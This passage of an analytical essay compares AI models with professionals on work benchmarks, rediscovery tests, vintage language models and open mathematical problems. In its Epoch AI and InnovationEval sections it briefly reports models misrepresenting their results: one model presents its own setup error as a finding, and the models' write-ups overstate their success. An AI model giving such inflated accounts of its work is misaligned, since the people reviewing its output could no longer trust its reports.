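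A ranking also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (about 3% were "catastrophic"), and in 23% of them the new graders preferred GPT-5's version.

### Checking every requirement

Sun and colleagues wanted to measure professional work without relying on anyone's overall preference. More than 250 experts contributed tasks in 55 fields, based on projects that had taken them days or weeks. A suitable task might be to place a running cheetah in a video of a different race. For most tasks, a program checks the product against the expert's own. Many tasks also have a basic requirement, such as a cutting path that keeps a machine tool from hitting anything. A product that fails this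 requirement gets zero for the whole task.

GPT-5.5's 24.0% was the best result on the 152 public tasks, using OpenAI's Codex harness. Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0% with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. These percentages count only tasks with full credit, and GPT-5.5's average scores were much higher:

| Set of tasks | Tasks | Full credit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
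| At least one from each field | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The hardest set contains tasks that most agents never pass, so a pass rate near zero is partly a result of how the researchers chose the tasks. In a sample of failures by Claude Opus 4.7, about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Agents often wrote a quick script when the job required specialised software.

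Sun and colleagues did not report a score for people attempting the tasks, although a College Fix headline, *'Far from human level'* (2026), presented these results as a comparison with people. The experts who contributed the projects would get full marks almost by definition, because their work is the answer key. It is unknown how often another professional would pass within the agents' five-hour limit.

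A study of accountants suggests that people's pass rate on such tests can be surprisingly low. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes the study, which was run by Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data and services to AI companies and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, who averaged about five and a half years of experience, to work through four simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark. Each task was a month-end close, in which an accountant settles a company's books for the month. The accountants had to search the company's files for the right figures, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

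The accountants averaged about 37% without AI, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got everything right in all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%.

The accountants' best attempt scored about 90%, so none of them got a task completely right. Under the full-credit rule in *Agents' Last Exam*, their pass rate would have been zero. A pass rate of 24% is therefore not evidence that a model is far below human level until someone measures people on the same tasks. The accountants did different tasks, so their scores don't show that GPT-5.5 would beat professionals on the Berkeley tasks.

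The accountants scored low in large part because of how Mercor wrote and marked the tasks. Mercor had originally designed the tasks to make models fail, and they came to include realistic requirements that were hard to spot. Later figures also depended on earlier ones. Suppose a table has ten figures and eight of them depend on the opening balance. An accountant who picks the wrong balance but does everything else correctly scores 20%, although a supervisor could correct the whole table by changing one cell. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

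Opus 5's perfect record is strong evidence of its ability on these four tasks. If its true success rate on them were below about 86%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The record is much weaker evidence of its ability in accounting generally, because repeating the same four tasks doesn't test other kinds of accounting work.

### When nobody spells out the task

Mercor's tasks suited models because each task had a definite answer that a careful search of the files would reveal. As Barton points out, the tasks left out talking to clients, working out what to ask, and using background knowledge built up on the job. The accountants also couldn't ask a colleague for help, which may have lowered their scores.

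Patwardhan and colleagues directly tested the effect of less detailed instructions by shortening GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the product. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This finding may matter more to an employer than the main result, since requests at work seldom come with full instructions.

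Epoch AI has tried to keep that context by testing models on its own everyday work. Its senior researcher Anson Ho began this in *how close is ai to taking my job*, where he tried to automate his own tasks and the models failed all of them. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, drafting short research articles, planning research projects and running a pilot experiment (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

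Epoch AI scores models on each task against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that it could safely hand the task to a model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which they consider a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected every product or sent it back for changes.

Many of the models' mistakes were errors of judgement. In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics to imitate, but it crammed so much into one chart that it obscured the point. Models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearer.

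In the November round, which Hong graded by hand, no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop after their first attempt. They also ranked their own work above better work by people, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

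The lack of any passes depends partly on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, it could keep reporting that models pass none of the remaining tasks while giving models more of its work.

In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis also tested less fully specified work with GDPx, which it intends as a replacement for GDPval. In the finance tasks, for example, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so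 their low scores are not entirely due to a lack of ability.

### Choosing experiments

Research is harder for models than accounting because much of the skill is deciding what to try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of that skill by comparing how well models and experts choose experiments for a given problem and draw conclusions from the results. They used eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

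The participants described experiments in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Having the same agent do all the coding removed coding skill from the comparison, so a model could not beat an expert with a good idea just by programming faster or more reliably. It also means the result covers only part of a researcher's job.

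Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two researchers attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Researchers and models had the same limits of 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall.

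The main score, called the compute multiplier, measures how little processor time a participant needs:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours, to reach the same score

If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a result and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When two attempts end with different results, Jaffe and Sherburn use the weaker final result as the target for both. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

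They calculated this figure by measuring how much more efficient Opus 5.5 was than Claude Opus 5 and multiplying that by Opus 5's advantage over the experts. They did not compare Opus 5.5 with the experts directly.

A model can earn a multiplier of 2.3 with results only slightly better than an expert's, because progress on a research problem usually slows down and a small lead in quality can equal many hours of work. Suppose an expert has 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, while a model has 100 after 20. The model gets a multiplier of 2, although it was only five points ahead after 20 hours. Models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final results relative to the experts', with processor time left out, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

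Participants could also quickly get a reliable score for each attempt, which is rare in real research. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of the problems and tested two models again. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which would put it well behind the experts instead of slightly ahead. But the experts had access to the scores, so this comparison is unfair to the model. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

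Efficiency did not require original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods. The models' lack of invention is therefore not evidence that they were worse than people on these problems. The experts were better at judging results. The strongest measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

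*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of problem, which many researchers would consider the most important part of judgement. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than its models at choosing promising directions, though one doubted that their advantage would last long. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a measured result, but there is no quick way to measure whether a research direction was worth choosing. Anthropic's TASTE tests this kind of judgement using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It scores models by whether they prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers, so a model would lose marks for correctly spotting a good idea the researchers had overlooked.

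### Which professionals the model has to match

"Professional" refers to different people in each study, and the studies use their work differently.

| Study | People | What the model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Barton | 12 accountants, about 5.5 years' experience on average | Their average score |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals, 14 years' experience on average | The product supplied with each task |
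| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 AI researchers | The best attempt at each problem |
| Hong | Epoch AI's employees | The standard Epoch AI expects of them |
| Sun and colleagues | No human test-takers reported | Every requirement of the task |

Whether a model beats professionals can depend on whether its score is compared with their average or their best attempt. GPT-5 scored 69%, nearly double the accountants' average but well below their best attempt. Opus 5 beat both.

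*TasteVal* compares models with the best expert attempt at each problem, which is a harder test than comparing them with the average attempt. Each problem had three experts on average, and a model exactly as good as a typical expert would beat all three only about a quarter of the time. Still, a larger group of experts would probably have included someone better.

GDPval gives people an advantage because the professional who set the task also produced the human work. That person has years of experience with similar work and knows exactly what the request means. Another professional in the same occupation, starting from the same written request, might lose to the original work fairly often. GDPval's results do not show how often, so a model that wins half its comparisons could already be better than a typical colleague.

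Epoch AI's test shows how much the choice of people to compare models with can matter, even for one piece of work. Hong judged that two Claude models could analyse a data centre as well as a contractor, but not to the standard expected of an employee. A company that usually hires contractors for this analysis could reasonably call the models human-level at it, while Epoch AI could not. Epoch AI's standard is also what it expects of its staff, not an average of scores they have achieved, and in most workplaces employees' first drafts need changes too.

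### Counting time and money

Models compare much better with professionals when cost is considered. In Mercor's study, Claude Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each requirement it met, while the accountants cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. Part of this difference arose because the accountants met only about 37% of the requirements. They cost about $3.80 per requirement attempted, which is about 18 times the model's $0.21 per requirement met.

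These figures exclude the cost of checking the model's work. In GDPval, experts needed 109 minutes on average to assess work that had taken 404 minutes to produce, or 27% of the time. If an accountant needed the same proportion of the time to check Opus 5's tables, the cost per requirement would rise from $0.21 to about $1.24. The model would still be about eight times cheaper than the accountants, but most of its cost would be human labour.

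Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the effect of checking for GPT-5. The model alone was about 90 times as fast as a professional. They then assumed that an expert reviews its work and redoes the whole task whenever the work is worse than a person's. If H is the human's time, M the model's, R the time for review and w the model's success rate, the average time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

With H = 404 minutes, M = 4.5, R = 109 and w = 0.39, T is about 360 minutes. The professional would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

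At a success rate of 85%, close to GPT-5.5's score, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 2.3. Even a model that never failed could not bring it above about 3.6, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review. Faster checking would therefore help much more than faster models. The calculation may understate the speed-up, since it assumes that the expert starts again even when the model's work is usable or needs only a small correction. It also leaves out the harm from mistakes that the reviewer misses, which in some jobs could far outweigh the savings.

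*TasteVal* shows that a comparison at equal computation can differ from one at equal cost. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay. A company could therefore run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result. For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn think their comparison may understate what models could do with a similar budget. This reasoning applies less to Epoch AI's graphics or research plans, because someone would have to look through all 32 versions to find the best.

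## The Einstein test: rediscovering what is already known

In *TasteVal*, neither the models nor the experts submitted a method with a component that was new to the literature, so we can't learn from the study whether a model can come up with an important new idea. One way to find out is a rediscovery test, in which researchers withhold a known discovery from a model and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Because they know the right answer in advance, they can judge the model's theory without waiting years for experiments. However, the training data of nearly every capable model already contains the answer.

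In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a test of this kind using general relativity, the theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time caused by matter and energy. A developer would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find the theory, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

### What was left to discover in 1911

The choice of year matters because Einstein found the theory in stages, which Zahavy (2026) summarises in *LLMs can't jump*. In 1907, while reviewing his earlier theory of special relativity, Einstein realised that acceleration mimics gravity. Someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor as they do on Earth. Einstein later called this idea, the equivalence principle, the happiest thought of his life. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

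Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann then looked for equations. They found the right measure of curvature, the Riemann tensor, but wrongly decided that it could not reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 they published different, incorrect equations. Einstein did not present the correct ones until 25 November 1915.

A model trained on text up to 1911 could therefore have read about the equivalence principle, which Einstein had already published. It would still have to connect gravity with curvature and find the equations, which would be an extraordinary achievement. But a test of whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle on its own would need training text that stops in about 1906.

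### A fuller protocol

In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a more general procedure, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developer gives the testers the system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles everything that people knew before it. The system can train on this material and consult it during the test. The testers check that it has had no other source of knowledge.
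3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, taking care not to hint at the solution.
4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If it asks for the result of an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the data. If the experiment was not possible, they tell it so, and it can design another one for them to carry out.
5. The test ends when the system announces that it has finished, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

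Benrimoh and colleagues leave open the time limit and the number of breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce. They also suggest a later version in which a system that has passed gets all of today's knowledge and tries to make a new breakthrough.

It is hard to write a test question without hints. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain either the behaviour of light or time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks). But physicists before 1905 were not trying to explain slow clocks. The equation for a moving observer's time already existed, and Henri Poincaré had called the result "fictitious time". Einstein's contribution was to treat this time as real, so a question about time dilation gives away much of the answer.

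The rule for ending the test also seems too strict. In 1913 Einstein believed his equations were essentially right, but they were wrong, so under this protocol he would have failed the test two years before he found general relativity. A fairer rule would let the system publish a mistake, receive objections and continue, as scientists do.

### Models that have read only old text

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. The best-known attempt to rediscover physics with one is Machina Mirabilis, by Michael Hla, who trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He described to the model the results of experiments that later led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, and asked it to explain them. It occasionally had the right idea, stating that light consists of definite quantities of energy and suggesting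 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla saw these answers as glimpses of intuition from a model that was too small to reason properly.

Even that assessment may be too generous. Newton argued that light consists of particles, so a model trained on old books could produce a sentence resembling quantum theory by repeating a much older idea. A reader who knows how physics turned out will also notice the one promising sentence among many poor ones. Later ideas may also have reached the model after its main training. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hla's model, also called GPT-1900, learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models.

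Talkie is a much larger vintage model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could learn to program in Python, a language invented decades after its training text ends. They showed vintage models a few example programs, gave them 100 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a lenient measure, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would solve a problem about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

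The vintage models still did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some understanding of how to reverse an operation, but inventing a theory requires much more.

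Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin at understanding language and handling numbers but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that poor transcription and the different mix of subjects in old text explain some of the rest.

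Talkie's training ended too late for Hassabis's test, because by 1930 general relativity was in the textbooks. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Igor Sikorsky's 1935 patent for a helicopter. TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues trained on text up to 1913, is much closer to the right date. Their results show how far these models are from the level that the test requires:

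| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier school science | Harder school science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

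The model that suggested gravity and acceleration are equivalent did no better on the harder multiple-choice questions from a grade-school science exam than guessing, which would score about 25%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vintage models, because the tests use modern English. Luo and colleagues took the everyday situations that would have made sense in the past and rewrote them in the style of the 1800s. GPT-2 XL's score fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, and Qwen3-4B's lead over Talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2. Modern wording therefore explains a large part of the gap on that test, but probably less of the gap in science, where the vintage models also lack knowledge.

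Much larger vintage models have been slow to appear. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter Talkie as one of the largest.

### Too little old text, and too many leaks

Developers cannot simply train a vintage model as large as today's best, because people wrote far less before 1911 than they have since. Talkie was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. If parameters and data should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, a model ten times larger would need 2.6 trillion tokens. Levine and colleagues think they can collect "well over a trillion" tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but an earlier cutoff would leave less text.

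Physics text is even scarcer. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens, but nearly 98% came from a single collection of Harvard library books and only 0.13% from Royal Society papers. Their text is also in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he read and argued with published in German. A model trained on it would have to discover general relativity without much of the literature Einstein used.

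Poor transcription makes the shortage worse. Older software for turning scanned pages into text makes so many mistakes that a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* can become almost unreadable. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on such text achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription systems are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose.

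Later knowledge can also enter the training data through modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated documents. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but some later knowledge remained. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

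Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. The instruction-trained version of Talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of events before its cutoff and none after it. When the date was not required, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. The 0.9% may understate the leakage, because a model that fails to recall many of the events it has read about will also miss some of the later ones that leaked in.

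For a rediscovery test, the average amount of leakage matters less than whether anything about the particular discovery leaked. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, one of them about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first year of publication. Scientific journals often run for a century or more, so a 1920s volume that explains general relativity could easily be given a Victorian date.

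### Disguising the answer

The alternative is to take a strong modern model and try to keep it from using what it knows. Yakura and colleagues point out that telling it to pretend the year is 1911 is unreliable, because later knowledge still affects its answers. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their fields, so that a model has to work out the solution rather than recognise it.

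An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an idea of how much a disguise can change the result. A model with 20 billion parameters from OpenAI saw two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. For example, Hendrik Lorentz explained the behaviour of light while keeping the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry it, and Einstein did without one. In the disguised versions, the researchers replaced every identifying name. They either kept or removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The model saw each episode 12 times in each version:

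| Episode | Named | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model did well when it could recognise the episode but no better than chance overall when it could not. Relativity was the exception because its algebra identified it. The theory depends on the factor 1/√(1 − v²), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and anyone who has studied relativity will recognise this factor even if v is renamed. Other famous theories in physics have the same problem, since the equations that make up the discovery also identify it.

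The model did worse on the other episodes than the overall figures suggest. Excluding relativity, it scored 17 out of 48 (35%) with the statistics, which is worse than guessing. Random answers would rarely produce this result, so the model seems to have preferred the wrong explanation in some cases.

*Null Controls* concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling these five episodes, not judging them, and doesn't generalise beyond them. But the model also scored 83% on the episodes the researchers had made up as controls when these had their original names, even though it presumably had no history to recall. This complicates the conclusion, because meaningful names may help a model reason about a problem as well as remember the answer. A physicist would also find a theory harder to judge if someone replaced "mass" and "light" with arbitrary symbols.

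The experiment's task is also much easier than a real rediscovery, because the model only had to choose between two finished explanations. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one might judge disguised theories better, but it would probably also recognize more of them despite the disguise.

### Discoveries too recent for the model to have read

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, avoids both problems by using a discovery made after the models were trained. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Without any information about this method, the models had to find any new training technique that improved performance as much. They could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computation.

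GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the starting method solved 50 problems out of 100 and the human method solved 70, 15% of the gain would mean solving 53. The models' write-ups also exaggerated their success.

This is a better test than Hassabis's in several ways. It uses the strongest models available instead of one limited to old books. A model can pass with a different method from the human researchers' if it works equally well. It can also get partial credit, whereas a system taking the Einstein Test either reproduces the breakthrough or fails.

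However, each discovery can only be used as a test for a short time. Two newer models already knew about the method and did better for that reason. They still did not achieve its full gain, so some of the earlier models' shortfall may have come from poor experiments rather than a lack of ideas.

One method is also a very small sample, and nobody gave other researchers the same task and budget. Most of the many people looking for better training methods at the time did not find this one. Epoch AI compared the models with the researchers who found it, so a typical researcher might also have fallen well short.

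Unpublished research also avoids contamination. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their research questions. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. Those researchers rejected both of the papers the agents produced.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When criticised, they added caveats to their findings but hardly changed their approach. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Even so, leaving that much of the budget unused is a failure of persistence, regardless of the reviewers' taste.

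Keeping agents off the internet does not ensure originality either. Prime Intellect, an AI company, cut off access in one experiment because its agents had previously relied too much on other people's work. The agents still produced no fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best resembled ones already in the literature.

### Whether a language model can make the leap

Zahavy, who works at Hassabis's company, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity, however much computation they had. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction, which finds a general rule from many examples; deduction, which works out what follows from assumptions; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. In his view, models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but they cannot use abduction to produce new axioms.

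He argues that induction could not have led to general relativity, because the old theory's predictions were almost all correct. Experiments had shown that bodies of different composition fall at the same rate to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had very little error to reduce, and adding a planet would probably have been a simpler way to reduce it than replacing Newton's account of space and time.

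Deduction could not have been enough either, because it has to start from axioms. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, or find the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. But it could not come up with the equivalence principle. Einstein did so by imagining how it would feel to fall, and a model trained on text has no experience of falling. Zahavy therefore expects progress to come from world models, which simulate an environment that an AI can act in.

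The distinction between inventing axioms and deriving their consequences is useful, but the claim that models are "structurally incapable" of inventing axioms goes further than the evidence. Einstein had a reason to look for a new theory even without bad predictions, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance and did not fit with the physics of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy himself thinks a model might find such a conflict in the literature. A small training error does not prevent a model from working on a contradiction it has found while reasoning. It could then propose many theories and reject any that do not reproduce both Newton's law for weak gravity and the orbit of Mercury, two checks that Einstein used.

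The ARC-AGI puzzles are another difficulty for the argument. Zahavy accepts that they require an abductive leap, since a solver must find a hidden rule from a handful of examples. Claude Opus 5 has scored above 90% on each of the first two sets, so models can make at least small leaps of this kind. He would reply that the puzzles leave out the imagined physical experience he considers essential.

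However, it isn't obvious what that experience adds. The important fact about Einstein's lift is that everything inside falls at the same rate, which physicists had written about since Galileo. A model would get the same fact from a simulator built on Newton's laws. It would still have to infer that this was a deep principle and not a coincidence, and observing more falling objects would not settle that. It clearly helped Einstein to imagine the scene, but that doesn't mean the idea can only be reached through the senses.

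Zahavy's argument applies to the physical sciences, so the AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 do not refute it. But they weaken one piece of his evidence, that language models in 2024 struggled to work out the rules of basic arithmetic.

Hassabis's test would not settle the matter either. A model trained on text up to 1911 could read about the equivalence principle, so by Zahavy's account the hardest step would already be done. If the model passed, Zahavy could say it had only carried out the deduction, and if it failed, the cause might be too little text. Testing Zahavy's argument would require a cutoff of about 1906, or a discovery from after the model's training that required a new principle.

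### Almost no physicist would have passed

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has described being an excellent student who could predict his exam questions. When he started a doctorate at MIT, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, because he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He argues that answering known questions well is a different talent from asking new ones. His story also shows how few people would pass the Einstein test, since even someone good enough for a doctorate at MIT would, by his own account, not have passed it.

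Einstein was the only physicist alive in 1911 to complete general relativity by his own route, though the mathematician David Hilbert was close behind in 1915. Romero and colleagues proposed a scale on which a tenth as many people can answer the questions at each higher level. General relativity would be at about level 9, since roughly 1.8 billion people were alive then. Einstein also needed eight years from his first idea and Grossmann's help with the mathematics.

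A model that failed could therefore still be as good as nearly every physicist who has ever lived, so the test is unsuitable for Legg's minimal AGI, which requires only what typical people can do. It is a reasonable test of Hassabis's standard, since he wants a system to match the full range of human abilities, including the rarest. Even then, requiring one particular discovery is odd, because Charles Darwin would almost certainly have failed a test on gravity.

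A pass would be much more informative than a failure. Nobody gets the equations of general relativity by luck, so if the testers could rule out leaks and hints, one success would be strong evidence of exceptional scientific ability. If a model failed, testing it on easier discoveries would help show how far it had got. Several people made some of these discoveries independently, as Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. If testers ranked discoveries by how many people at the time were working on the problem and how many solved it, a model's results would give at least a rough idea of which scientists it could match.

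## Open mathematical problems as a test of discovery

A model that solves an open problem, meaning a mathematical question that nobody has settled, can't just be remembering the solution. This avoids the need in rediscovery tests to hide a published answer from the model. Checking is also easier than in most sciences. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, and people only need to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one they wanted. Earlier failed attempts to solve the problem also provide a rough human baseline.

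All three advantages have limits. Sometimes a problem counts as open only because nobody has noticed the paper that answers it. The mathematician Paul Erdős left 1,179 conjectures, and AI had helped settle about 100 of them by early 2026. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) describes the first successes as a kind of literature search, though in at least two cases ChatGPT constructed an original proof. A model might also draw on unpublished work. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of moving fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic then suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

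Past failure to solve a problem is a strong baseline only if people tried hard. Thousands of mathematicians may have tried and failed to prove a famous conjecture, while an obscure one may have had three people's attention for an afternoon. Experts estimated how long each open problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* would take someone working full time to solve, and their answers ranged from one to four weeks up to three to ten years. A model that solves a problem at the bottom of that range has done about a month's research, which is impressive but much less so than solving a problem that mathematicians have worked on unsuccessfully for a century.

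### First Proof

*The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged current models able to solve problems at about contest level. In February, a group of research mathematicians started the First Proof project and posted ten problems they had solved but not published. Models collectively solved at least six. But Harvard University reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much people had helped.

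The organisers therefore ran the next round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from different fields, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Contributors first tried their problems on several models, which solved none of the final ten. Four systems then had 24 hours to work without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses that university teams had built around public models.

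Thirty specialists refereed the systems' 39 papers without knowing which system had written each one. A paper passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if any mathematician in the field could fix it without the referee needing to check the correction.

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The best system passed on six, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The time that people had needed was a poor guide to which problems the systems could solve:

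| Field of the problem | Time people needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days | Three of four systems passed |
| Discrete geometry | Years, for a similar problem already published | Three of four systems passed |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of one person's working time | No system made substantial progress |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | One system found a correct proof by a new route |

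The metric geometry problem took its author, Larry Guth, only three or four full days of work, but no system solved it. The three systems that solved the discrete geometry problem adapted Richard Schwartz's published proof of a similar result.

Castelvecchi's headline is true only in a limited sense. The test included only problems that someone had already solved, so the human score was ten out of ten by design. No other mathematicians tried the same ten problems in 24 hours. Few would know enough about both computability theory and von Neumann algebras to attempt problems in both, so an individual would probably have scored well below six. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts at all ten problems cost $117, while the most expensive harness cost $4,799.

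### The October manuscripts

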